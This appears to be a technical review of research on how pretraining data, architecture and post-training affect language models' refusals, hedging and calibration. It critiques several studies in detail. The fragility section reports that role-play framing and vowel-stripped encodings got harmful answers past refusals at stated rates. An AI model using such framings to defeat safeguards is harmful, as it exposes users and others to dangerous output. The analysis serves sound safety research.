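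Nguyen and colleagues call the differences between families architecture-dependent, which goes further than their evidence. One explanation they offer for Gemma's unusual pattern is that Google trained it by distillation, which teaches a model to imitate a larger model's predictions. Distillation is a training method, and Meta could have applied it to Llama's design.

The measurements are also somewhat noisy. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the ranking of components in Qwen3 stayed similar (rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.90), but Gemma's ranking was unstable after SFT (0.45) and ORPO (0.39). Between two runs of the same Gemma checkpoint with matched settings, the responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

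### Fragility

The same study has some evidence that model families differ in which attacks break their refusals. Llama and Gemma after SFT were most vulnerable to changes of framing. Role-play prompts, for example, got harmful answers from Llama 65% of the time. Qwen3 resisted these better but had more trouble with encoded requests, such as ones with the vowels removed, which still succeeded 18.3% of the time after ORPO. The study used only 60 prompts of each type.

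Nguyen and colleagues connect this to Qwen3's reliance on MLPs. However, Qwen3's base model already gave harmful answers to more than 70% of requests in both encodings they tested, so the weakness existed before the fine-tuning that was supposed to build the refusal mechanism. A simpler explanation is that Qwen3 learned to read encoded text in pretraining, but its training data contained few refusals in response to such text.

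Steering also affected the model families differently. When the researchers pushed Llama's SFT version along its refusal direction at a strength of 10, its accuracy on 200 multiple-choice questions fell from 35.5% to zero. Gemma's SFT version stayed at about 53% at a strength of 20. The researchers conclude that safety and general ability overlap more in Llama than in Gemma.

But the same strength can disturb different models by different amounts. Adding a vector αv to an activation h produces a change of relative size α‖v‖/‖h‖, and the typical length of h differs between models. A vector that overwhelms Llama's activations could change Gemma's only slightly. To compare fragility fairly, researchers would have to scale the vector to each model's activations.

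### Two multimodal models with one language network

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to give stronger evidence for an architectural effect. The researchers trained three multimodal models, which take images as well as text, to refuse questions that an image cannot answer. Such refusals are closer to admitting ignorance than to declining a dangerous request. The table shows how often each model refused when given 900 of these questions and no instruction to refuse.

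| Added training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| SFT | 87.7% | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| DPO | 40.4% | 31.1% | 88.7% |
| ORPO | 83.9% | 87.3% | 94.2% |
| SimPO (another preference method) | 20.0% | 27.7% | 38.9% |

SFT brought all three models to similar refusal rates, but DPO did not. Different starting rates cannot explain this, because under the reweighting formula the same difference in reward should multiply the odds of a refusal by the same factor, whatever the starting rate. DPO multiplied those odds by about 4 in InternVL3-2B, 1.2 in InternVL3-8B and 15 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Suresh and colleagues describe DPO as behaving differently across architectures.

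The two larger models, however, have closely related language networks. In *InternVL3*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that they built the 8B model on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and the 2B model on Qwen2.5-1.5B. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba also started its multimodal models from pretrained Qwen2.5 weights. If the design of the language network determined the response to DPO, InternVL3-8B should have behaved like Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but it behaved much more like InternVL3-2B.

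The models still differ in architecture outside the core of the language network. They use different vision encoders (the networks that turn an image into input for the language model) and mark the positions of tokens differently. Their training also differs a great deal. InternVL3's mixed image and text training used about 200 billion tokens, and Qwen2.5-VL's used about 4 trillion. Each developer then applied its own post-training, which for InternVL3 already included a form of DPO. Any of these differences could have changed how the models responded to the new preference data.

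The models split the same way when Suresh and colleagues changed the position of an instruction to refuse if the image did not contain enough evidence. Placing it after the question instead of before lowered refusals by about 8 percentage points in both InternVL3 models but raised them by 14.9 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has a closely related language network.

High refusal rates could also be misleading. In one of the two prompt conditions, 24.1% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses after DPO used refusal language but still attempted an answer, so part of its apparent sensitivity to DPO was a change in wording.

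### Why a location is not a cause

Du and colleagues found the most effective refusal direction at layer 11 in the base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, about a third of the way through the model. In both versions of Gemma 2 9B, it was at layer 23, just over halfway through. The best layer differed between the two families but did not change with post-training. This suggests that the architecture, the pretraining data or both had fixed its depth by the end of pretraining.

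In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for refusals in the weights instead of the activations. They took pairs of models with the same architecture, one with safety training and one without, and copied some of the safety-trained weights into the other model. Their largest test used 100 harmful prompts that RealSafe-R1-7B refused and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered. Copying all the MLP weights made the DeepSeek model refuse 61 of them, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse 8.

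MLPs may hold most of the refusal behaviour mainly because they hold most of the network's weights. These two models share the dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B, in which each layer has about 204 million MLP weights and 29 million attention weights. Copying the MLPs therefore transfers about seven times as many weights as copying the attention weights, and it produced between seven and eight times as many refusals.

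Attention must matter as well. The two partial copies together account for at most 69 of the 100 refusals, so for at least 31 prompts, copying only the MLPs or only the attention weights was not enough. The MLP copy also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention copy.

Zong and colleagues also copied the MLPs in blocks of four layers. In two model pairs, each tested on three sets of harmful prompts, the best block to copy first was always layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0), but some of the margins were narrow. In the Llama pair, copying this block produced two refusals out of 30 on one set, one on another and none on the third, where it was chosen because of safe answers that weren't refusals. In the test with 100 prompts, it produced 13 refusals, and the next best block produced 11. Copying all the weights of the first, middle or last five layers produced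 8 refusals each time, which doesn't suggest that refusal is strongly concentrated in the middle layers.

Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, found the largest effects of patching near the end of the network, partly because of the method itself. Replacing all the activations after the last layer produces the output for the harmless prompt, so Δ is 1 by definition. Patching late layers can therefore show a large effect even if the network detected the harmful request much earlier. Copying weights instead tests which of the changes made by safety training are enough to produce a refusal in another model.

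Neither method can show that architecture caused the behaviour. Every learned behaviour depends on some of the weights, so a careful search will find a location for refusals in any network that refuses. A location would suggest an architectural cause if it stayed the same when the training data changed and moved when the architecture changed. In Llama, the most influential component moved from an attention head to MLPs when only the fine-tuning changed. The two models in each of Zong and colleagues' pairs share one architecture, so their transplants can only locate differences that came from training.

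### Recurrent, mixture-of-experts and diffusion models

The models compared so far are all built around transformers, and less similar designs would give a stronger test. Falcon-Mamba has no attention layers and can still refuse requests, but its developers did not train a matching transformer, so it can't show whether removing attention makes refusals easier or harder to learn.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. If the router sent most harmful requests to the same experts, refusals might depend on those few, and a rewording that changed the route might avoid a refusal. This is a guess. Nguyen and colleagues left such models out because patching a layer would not show which expert was responsible.

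Diffusion language models fill in many positions of a response over several rounds, whereas the models above write from left to right. Refusal training in ordinary chat models mostly changes the first few tokens, and those tokens may have less influence on the response when the model does not write it in order. Testing this would again require a diffusion model and an ordinary one with the same training data.

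For recurrent designs, a nearly matched pair already exists. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to be largely comparable to Olmo 3 7B. They kept a quarter of the layers as attention layers and replaced the rest with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design. Each recurrent head has a memory S of fixed size, which it updates at every token t:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − 2βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ.

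The key kₜ selects the part of the memory to change, βₜ controls how strongly to change it, and vₜ is the new content. The factor αₜ, between 0 and 1, makes older content fade. If α were 0.999 throughout, fading alone would reduce a token's contribution to about 2% of its original strength after 4,000 steps. If that token was the detail that made a request harmful, the recurrent layers might have lost it by the time the response began. But the network computes αₜ for each token, so training could lead it to preserve such details, and the remaining attention layers can still access earlier tokens directly.

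Merrill and colleagues trained the hybrid much as Olmo 3 was trained, but they lightly filtered the mid-training data, doubled the batch size at that stage and merged the results of two mid-training runs. The hybrid also learned faster, reaching Olmo 3's score on a general knowledge benchmark with 49% fewer training tokens, so the two designs are not equally capable after training on the same amount of data. Since weak models often refuse because they can't do what the user asked, a fair test would compare the designs twice, once after the same amount of training and once at the same level of ability.

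Merrill and colleagues applied Olmo 3's post-training recipe to the hybrid as a proof of concept but did not consider safety. Wang and colleagues have already tested the base version of Olmo 3 7B on XSTest. Someone could complete the comparison of base models by giving the same requests to the hybrid's base model, in several prompt formats because base models are so sensitive to the prompt.

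## Hedging and expressions of uncertainty

Post-training usually makes a model refuse harmful requests more often. Its effect on hedging is harder to describe because "hedging" covers several behaviours, and post-training can make one more common and another rarer. A model may express doubt about a fact ("I think it's Nouakchott"), say that it doesn't know, add a disclaimer such as a reminder that it is an AI or advice to see a doctor, or decline to take sides on a contested question.

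There is also much less evidence on hedging than on refusals. Researchers who study refusals have public benchmarks, purpose-built classifiers and tests of twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints. For hedging, the most direct comparison of base and tuned models covers two older model families and shows only which kind of expression each model preferred. Counts that compare disclaimers in base and tuned models are hard to find.

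### Doubt about facts

Base models have plenty of hedged text to learn from. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that people used hedging terms roughly 40% more often than language models did when advising quiz-takers. Both were trying to persuade, which probably discouraged hedging, so ordinary writing may contain more of it.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted weakeners, such as "I'm not sure", and strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% certain", in base and tuned models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They tested davinci (a base model), text-davinci-002 (after SFT) and text-davinci-003 (after RLHF) from the GPT-3 family, as well as Llama 2 base models and their chat versions. The base and SFT models used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF models used more strengtheners.

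This result is more about which words the models chose than how much they hedged. Of the 49 prompt templates, 40 asked the model to express its certainty and another eight asked it to explain its reasoning. With the one plain template, only 5% of answers from nine tuned models expressed any level of certainty. The reversal also didn't hold for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which still used more weakeners than strengtheners.

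Because davinci dates from 2020, its preference for weakeners can't come from chatbot transcripts. Newer base models are harder to interpret. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that no one can rule out that base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' outputs, so their hedges may partly reflect those models' post-training.

Recent tuned models still rarely hedge, even when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions. Each question had a full version and one that left out the main subject, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The share of wrong answers they hedged ranged from 17.5% for Nemotron 3 Super to 39.2% for Gemma 4.

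Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. But the wording was a weak predictor of errors, with an AUROC of only 0.56. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks less certain than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half, so chance is 0.5.

Two choices in the study probably lowered the count of hedges. The system prompt told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", and the raters reserved the "hedged" label for expressions such as "I think" and "might". They put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements. A broader definition would raise the count, though it might not separate right from wrong answers any better.

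### How raters can train doubt away

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project with questions about capital cities and short responses that differed in certainty. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, responses with expressions of certainty (strengtheners) scored 0.82, and responses with expressions of uncertainty (weakeners) scored −1.86. A model tuned on these scores would mostly answer without either and, if a prompt demanded one, would tend to pick a strengthener. The RLHF models behaved similarly.

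The preference data behind the reward model were far less one-sided. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the preferred responses and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Since every comparison has one preferred and one rejected response, a response with a weakener won about 47% of the time. Strengtheners appeared in 2.72% of preferred and 2.95% of rejected responses, a win rate of 48%. By these counts, the annotator bias against uncertainty that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues report is slight, and strengtheners did almost as badly.

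A slight preference can still have a large effect on the tuned model. Suppose raters' choices reflected only the hedge. The implied reward gap between a response without a weakener and one with it would be about

log(5.02/4.47) ≈ 0.12,

and preference tuning would divide the odds of hedging by e^(0.12/β). With β = 1 the odds would fall by only about a tenth. With β = 0.05, a much looser limit on how far the model may move, they would fall by a factor of about 10, and a model that had hedged 20% of its answers would hedge about 2% of them.

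Raters may also reject hedged answers because they are more often wrong. In the tests of tuned models, answers with weakeners were correct 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers with strengtheners. If hedged answers in the preference data were similarly inaccurate, a rater who cared only about accuracy would also reject them more often, and the tuned model might learn to stop hedging without making fewer errors. To tell whether raters object to the hedging or the errors, researchers would need pairs of responses that give the same answer in different wording.

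Losing the weakeners matters even if no strengtheners replace them. In an experiment by the same researchers, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on statements with a strengthener. When the response opened with a weakener, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

### Saying "I don't know"

Post-training seems to affect admissions of ignorance differently from expressions of doubt about a fact, though the two are easy to confuse. Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of Llama 2 base models and their RLHF versions in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*. They counted the hedge words in each response and tested whether the count could separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, such as what color iPhone Einstein preferred.

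The number of hedge words in a response distinguished unanswerable from answerable questions to some extent in the base models, with an AUROC of 0.69, and somewhat better after RLHF, at 0.75. Flagging the RLHF responses with the most hedge words caught nearly half of the unanswerable questions but also wrongly flagged 10% of the answerable ones. So base models already responded differently to unanswerable questions, and post-training strengthened the difference.

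Hedge words were almost useless for finding ordinary mistakes, with an average AUROC over five question sets of about 0.54 for the base models and 0.53 for the RLHF models. The two results are compatible because the wording of a question about Einstein's iPhone shows that its premise is absurd, whereas a question about an obscure capital looks just like one the model can answer. Post-training examples can easily teach a model to question an absurd premise, but teaching it to admit ignorance of a particular fact requires examples that match what that model doesn't know.

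The measure counts hedge words without correcting for length. If RLHF trained the model to write a long explanation whenever a question made no sense, the count would rise even if the rate of hedging stayed the same.

Sadi and colleagues found a similar divide in current models. On fully specified questions, the models attempted an answer 98.3% of the time, although 39.1% of those answers were wrong. When the subject was missing from the question, they asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time. Only 5.7% of the remaining answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

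### Knowledge-based and safety-based refusals

In base models' outputs, refusals due to ignorance were already hard to distinguish from refusals on principle. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether the two kinds also share a mechanism inside tuned models.

The researchers built 213 sets of four similar prompts. A set might contain a request for a fictional person's phone number (which the model lacks the information to answer), a request for a real person's private number (which it should decline), and a harmless version of each. They computed a direction for each kind of refusal in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and in copies with further refusal training. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in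 all six models.

The paper adds that each direction has a large component, 0.92 to 0.95 of its length, along a common axis halfway between the two. This is the same finding in another form. If the angle between two unit vectors is θ, each has a component of

cos(θ/2) = √((1 + cos θ)/2)

along the axis between them, which gives 0.92 for a cosine of 0.70 and 0.95 for 0.79. Even perpendicular vectors would have a component of 0.71.

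In a transfer test, a classifier trained to separate safety refusals from their harmless versions also classified 80% to 86% of knowledge cases correctly. One trained on knowledge refusals got only 58% to 63% of safety cases right, not far above chance. Son and colleagues infer that the safety direction captures more of what the two kinds of refusal share, and that features specific to each kind appear mainly in the later layers.

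The prompts may also explain this result. The knowledge prompts ask about invented people and things, so a classifier could do well by detecting unfamiliar names, which would not help with a request about a real person. The knowledge classifier separated these prompts from their harmless versions with about 95% accuracy, while the safety classifier reached 82% to 86% on its own task. This suggests that the knowledge prompts had an easy cue.

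If the two kinds of refusal share mechanisms, training one could change the other. Son and colleagues found that safety training followed by knowledge training substantially reduced the models' general ability and the number of factual questions they answered correctly, while the opposite order preserved both. The comparison did not include a base model, so it remains unclear whether pretraining had already linked the two kinds of refusal or post-training joined them by giving them the same wording.

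### Disclaimers and neutrality

The phrase "as an AI" probably originated in post-training, because few people had reason to write it before chatbots existed. But Olmo 3's pretraining data contain it, so a recent base model could produce the phrase without post-training.

SFT can easily teach disclaimers. If the example responses to medical questions end with advice to see a doctor, training makes that advice more probable after any similar question, including ones where the answer is certain. Preference tuning can reinforce this if raters are told to reward harmless responses. The same training could remove "I think" from an answer about a drug dose and add a warning to consult a pharmacist. This account is inferred from how the training methods work, and few studies have measured it directly at successive checkpoints.

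Sadi and colleagues used 50 harmless questions on safety topics to test whether tuned models adapt their warnings to the user. Users who claimed to be physicians or researchers received safety caveats at least as often as anonymous users, as we would expect if the topic triggers the caveat. But one question asked why people should never mix bleach and ammonia, where the warning is most of the answer, so expertise could make little difference in this test.

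The closest evidence on whether models take sides concerns agreement with the user. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested the published checkpoints of four open models, including Olmo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B. Post-training made all four agree more with a stance stated in the prompt. The largest increase came at the DPO stage of OLMo 3.1 32B, where the effect rose from 19 to 42 points. Agreeing with a user is different from volunteering an opinion, but a model firmly trained to be neutral should do less of both.

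Some developers clearly train models to be neutral. The same study found that recent frontier models were more resistant to users' suggestions, and it suggests that their training includes a step missing from the open recipes. Developers can also easily write "I don't take positions on political questions" into SFT examples, and the model's neutrality would then depend on their choice of data, as refusals do.

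Base models are as hard to score on neutrality as on refusals, since they may continue the prompt instead of answering it. *The One-Word Census* (2026) had a similar problem when it asked models to name one item from each of 96 categories. Between the base and SFT checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of responses that matched the most common answer among 105 other models rose from 23% to 54%. Part of that rise came from the model learning to answer. Its preference for common answers mostly predated SFT, since the base model already ranked the common answer first among the leading candidates in 68% of the categories, and that figure was the same after SFT.

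### Confidence in words and in probabilities

A model can state an answer flatly while giving it a low probability, or say "perhaps" before a nearly certain one. The probabilities are well calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Researchers usually sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

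where bin b holds n_b of the N answers, acc(b) is the share that are correct and conf(b) is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

Post-training often makes calibration worse. Tomani and colleagues cite several earlier studies that linked RLHF to miscalibration, including OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five newer pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on 22,267 factual questions. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence.

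| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Very confident answers that were wrong, base | Very confident answers that were wrong, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

At this level, the base models' error rates were about the 5% that good calibration allows, while the tuned models' were two to five times that. The tuned models' accuracy was also 8 to 11 percentage points lower. This drop explains only part of the rise in ECE, so their confidence must have increased too.

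Some of that confidence may be an artefact of the measure, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in an answer,

p̄ = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T)^(1/T).

Suppose a model gives the token that matters a probability of 50%. If the answer is only that token, the model's confidence, p̄, is 50%. If the answer is a 14-token sentence and the other 13 tokens are practically certain, p̄ is 0.5^(1/14), or about 95%. A chat model that answers in full sentences will therefore look more confident than a base model that gives only a name.

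The chat template accounts for much of the increase. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues removed the template and gave the tuned models the same plain prompts as the base models. The number of very confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral 7B, from 924 to 378 in Qwen3 8B and from 637 to 108 in the Llama model. They attribute most of the overconfidence to the weights, but removing the template eliminated between 47% and 83% of these errors. Without it, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many as the base models, so changes in the weights clearly contributed.

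(The exact counts deserve caution. The paper's main comparison lists 1,768 very confident errors for the tuned Qwen3 8B on the same questions, nearly twice the 924 in this test.)

Preference tuning can widen the gap between competing answers without limit. The DPO loss for a pair of responses has the form −log σ(z). Its slope, −σ(−z), shrinks as z grows but never reaches zero, so further training on the same pair keeps strengthening the model's preference for the chosen response, whether or not the model has any basis for it. When Huang and colleagues capped this growth in Mistral 7B, very confident errors fell by up to 35.3% compared with standard DPO. In a series of Llama 3.1 8B checkpoints, SFT had already narrowed the range of likely answers, and preference tuning then widened their lead over the others.

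Poorly calibrated probabilities can still show which answers most need checking. If tuning raises every 60% to 90% and every 80% to 97%, the model becomes overconfident, but the order of its answers from least to most certain stays the same. Tomani and colleagues found roughly this in Llama 2. RLHF made the answers less varied and more confident, but a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning still separated right from wrong on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78 for the base models.

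Huang and colleagues report the opposite for the same kind of measure, which fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 after tuning. They tested different models, and their figures come from a study of very confident errors. If the figures cover mainly such answers, repeated samples would agree largely because of how the answers were selected, leaving little disagreement for the measure to detect.

### The search for a mechanism

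Entropy neurons looked like a plausible cause of the change in confidence. These units in the last layer have large weights but push the scores of all tokens by similar amounts. Through the network's normalisation step, they can make its output more or less certain without changing which token ranks first. The effect resembles a change of temperature T in

p(k) = exp(z_k/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T),

where z_k is the score of token k. A lower T makes the leading token more probable.

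Du and colleagues identified the ten clearest entropy neurons in each of several base models and their tuned versions. The lists overlapped heavily, and the shared neurons had very similar weights, so they concluded that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence between base and tuned models. But the comparison used weights, and the same neuron can have a different effect if earlier layers activate it more strongly. Recording the neurons' activity on the same questions would be a more complete test.

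Huang and colleagues traced confident errors through the layers of Mistral 7B by converting intermediate activations into token scores. The wrong answer's lead stayed near zero for most of the network and passed 4 points, equivalent to odds of about 55 to 1, only in the last 15% of the layers. The confidence becomes visible there, but its cause could lie earlier. Correct answers settled just as late, so the timing can't be used to detect mistakes.

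### Training the hedges without changing the answers

Choosing a hedge appears to be a separate skill from estimating a probability, and a model given the right probability may still choose the wrong words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) had nine models describe simulated predictions using seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models often broke their own ordering of the phrases by using a stronger one for a lower probability, and giving them the exact summary figures did not solve the problem. The score also penalised models that used fewer than all seven phrases, so they may have lost some points for reasonable repetition.

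*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) introduces Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains an instruction-tuned model to word its answers according to its confidence in them. The method samples ten answers from the model to each of 5,654 factual questions. The confidence of a claim is the share of the other samples that don't contradict it. A fixed scale converts that number into a phrase, such as "possible" for 40–55% and "certain" for above 90%. Another model adds the phrase to the answer, and the original model then trains on the result.

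To score a response, the researchers compare C(a) with D(a), how certain the claim sounds on a scale from 0 to 1:

F = 1 − average of |D(a) − C(a)| over the claims in the response.

If a model names the same director in half of its samples but states the name without hedging, C is 0.5, D is 1 and the score is 0.5. Adding "possibly" would bring the score close to 1. The overall score averages these scores across levels of confidence, and an overall score of 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's consistency.

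OLMo 2 13B scored 0.52 before this training, or 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty. Afterwards it scored 0.78, and it did almost as well on two other question sets. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the question set. OLMo 2 7B improved from 0.53 to 0.79 and Tulu 3 8B from 0.52 to 0.71. Developers can therefore change how a model hedges without changing most of its answers. A model that doesn't express uncertainty may still have more confidence in some answers than in others.

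Hedges based on a model's consistency are unreliable when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. When Huang and colleagues repeated the questions that had produced very confident errors in tuned models, the models gave the same wrong answer every time for 68.4% of the errors. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would label such an answer "certain". Taking the consistency scores from the better-calibrated base model might avoid some of these cases, if the base model can answer the questions in a comparable form.

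## Changing behaviour through the pretraining data

Ordinary base models already refuse some harmful requests, probably because their training text includes people refusing things. If pretraining supplies part of a chat model's behaviour, changing the pretraining text should change that behaviour even when post-training stays the same. Several teams have tested this by pretraining their own models, which lets them choose the data, though the cost limits them to models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters.

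### One model with six different endings

Comparing released models such as Llama and Gemma can't isolate the effect of pretraining data, because the models also differ in architecture and post-training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) instead made six copies of a single OLMo 2 1B checkpoint, taken after about 49 billion tokens of training. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the amount already used.

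The six copies differed only in the text used in this final window. Two were trained on web pages chosen by different filters, and the other four on mathematical web text, synthetic textbooks, discussions of how AI should behave, or safety text. The safety text described harmful requests, gave unsafe draft answers, and then criticised or revised the drafts.

Every copy then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of them refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 preference pairs. In the notation R(A, D, P) for the refusal rate, the architecture A and the post-training data P stayed fixed, and only the end of the pretraining data D varied.

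For each copy, the researchers measured how much refusal DPO removed:

E = R(after SFT) − R(after DPO).

This distinguishes a model that keeps its refusals from one that started with more of them. The table gives E in percentage points for the safety copy, one of the web copies, and a model trained with SFT directly from the original checkpoint.

| Harmful requests | No final window | Web text | Safety text |
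|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

After SFT, the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests on average and the safety copy refused 88.2%. After DPO, these rates fell to about 57% for the web copy and 64% for the safety copy. The preference pairs rewarded helpfulness and did not target safety, so the drop in refusals was a side effect, as it may have been in Olmo 3.

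Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. The researchers trained both copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and both reached about 59% accuracy. During this training, the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 percentage points and the safety copy's fell by 6.1.

Lu and colleagues repeated SFT and DPO with three random seeds, but this doesn't show how much two runs of the same final window would differ by chance. Results from a second model family make chance a less likely explanation. In Pythia 1B, DPO reduced refusal by 25.3 points after training on web text and by 10.5 points after training on safety text.

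### What the safety text preserved

Lu and colleagues conclude that the final window has a lasting effect that ordinary tests after SFT can't detect. A simpler explanation may be that they counted refusals with greedy decoding, which hides how close a model was to complying.

Suppose one copy has a 60% probability of refusing a request and the other has 90%. With greedy decoding, both would usually refuse. If DPO then divides the odds of refusing by three, the first copy's odds fall from 1.5 to 0.5, a probability of 33%, and it starts to comply. The second copy's odds fall from 9 to 3, a probability of 75%, so it still refuses. The imprint might be only this kind of difference in probability, which sampling several responses to each request after SFT would reveal.

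The content of the window clearly mattered, though not in a consistent pattern. The other web text and the mathematical text did not protect refusals. The discussions of AI behaviour contained more stock refusal phrases than the safety text but had little consistent effect, so the safety copy probably did more than memorise stock phrases. But the synthetic textbooks, which had no focus on safety, produced a model whose final refusal rate did not differ significantly from the safety copy's (p = 0.59). With three runs per copy, the study could easily have missed a real difference, but it doesn't establish that only safety text protects refusals.

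The safety copy also kept more unwanted refusals. In a separate check, it retained 13.2 points more refusal than the web copy on XSTest's unsafe requests and 13.5 points more on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless or borderline prompts. A classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' outputs were. In OLMo, the safety text seems to have preserved refusal in general without making the model better at distinguishing when to refuse. Pythia did not show this side effect, as both of its copies had false-refusal rates of about 38%.

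General ability fell slightly, by 0.9 points on the average of four benchmarks. Lu and colleagues also searched the training texts for hedging phrases, but they did not count hedges in the models' answers, so the effect of the final window on hedging is unknown.

### Position and amount

The researchers trained two more copies on the same web and safety text in opposite orders to test whether the safety text had to come last. Averaged over the three sets of harmful requests, DPO lowered the refusal rate by about 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 when it came first. Another 500 million tokens of web text after the safety text were therefore enough to remove the benefit.

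The safety text's advantage also shrank when the final window came later in pretraining, from 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens to 3.0 at 504 billion (standard deviation 4.5, so possibly zero) and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. When the researchers shortened the window at 49 billion tokens instead, 50 million tokens of safety text still gave clear protection, but 5 million gave almost none. The window's share of pretraining matters in practice because developers now train even small models on trillions of tokens. Keeping the window at 1% of a 4-trillion-token run would take 40 billion tokens of safety text, but the study's whole safety corpus had 219 million, which the researchers repeated to fill the window.

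There was also less loss of refusals to prevent in the more fully trained model. At 4 trillion tokens, the web copy still refused about 85% of harmful requests after DPO, so its refusal rate can't have fallen by more than about 15 percentage points. This, rather than the smaller share of safety text, may explain part of the fading.

### Filtering, rewriting and tagging harmful text

*Safety Pretraining* made larger changes and applied them throughout pretraining. It trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. It used classifiers to score web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and treated each level differently.

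The researchers left text scored 0 unchanged. A language model rewrote text scored 1 to 3 to add context and explain the risks. For example, it turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned text scored 4 and 5 into dialogues where an assistant refuses, and then into "moral education", which is written like an article and explains why the behaviour is wrong.

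After pretraining, each model received instruction tuning that included safety examples, then fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. The mathematics data contained nothing harmful, but fine-tuning on such data often weakens refusals learned in earlier fine-tuning. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer after the mathematics fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Harmful answers |
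|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Safe text only | 43.8% |
| Safe and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues and moral education | 20.0% |
| Full set of measures, with tags and a special decoding method | 8.4% |

Before the mathematics training, all the models had seemed about equally safe. As in Lu and colleagues' experiment, the difference made by pretraining became visible only after further training that could weaken the refusals.

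Training on safe text alone made the model less safe than training on all the text. The researchers suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This fits the two-step account of refusal, in which the model first recognises harm. But the difference is only five points, and another pretraining run might have given a different result.

The last row of the table depends on more than the data. The researchers inserted a special marker at random positions in harmful text, amounting to 5% of its length, so that the model learned to predict the marker near harmful content. During generation, the decoding method keeps several partial responses and, at each step, discards the half with the highest

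P(marker | request, response so far).

This works somewhat like an external filter, except that the warning comes from the model's own predictions. It also protects only people who use that decoding method, since anyone who downloads the weights can generate text without it.

The paper argues that the model has to learn the marker in pretraining, because a model that learned it only during instruction tuning still gave harmful answers about 30% of the time, compared with about 8% for one that learned it in pretraining. However, the 8% figure matches the result for the full set of measures, while the comparison model had standard pretraining. The gap therefore probably reflects the rewritten text, refusal dialogues and moral education as well as the timing of the marker.

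### When to start

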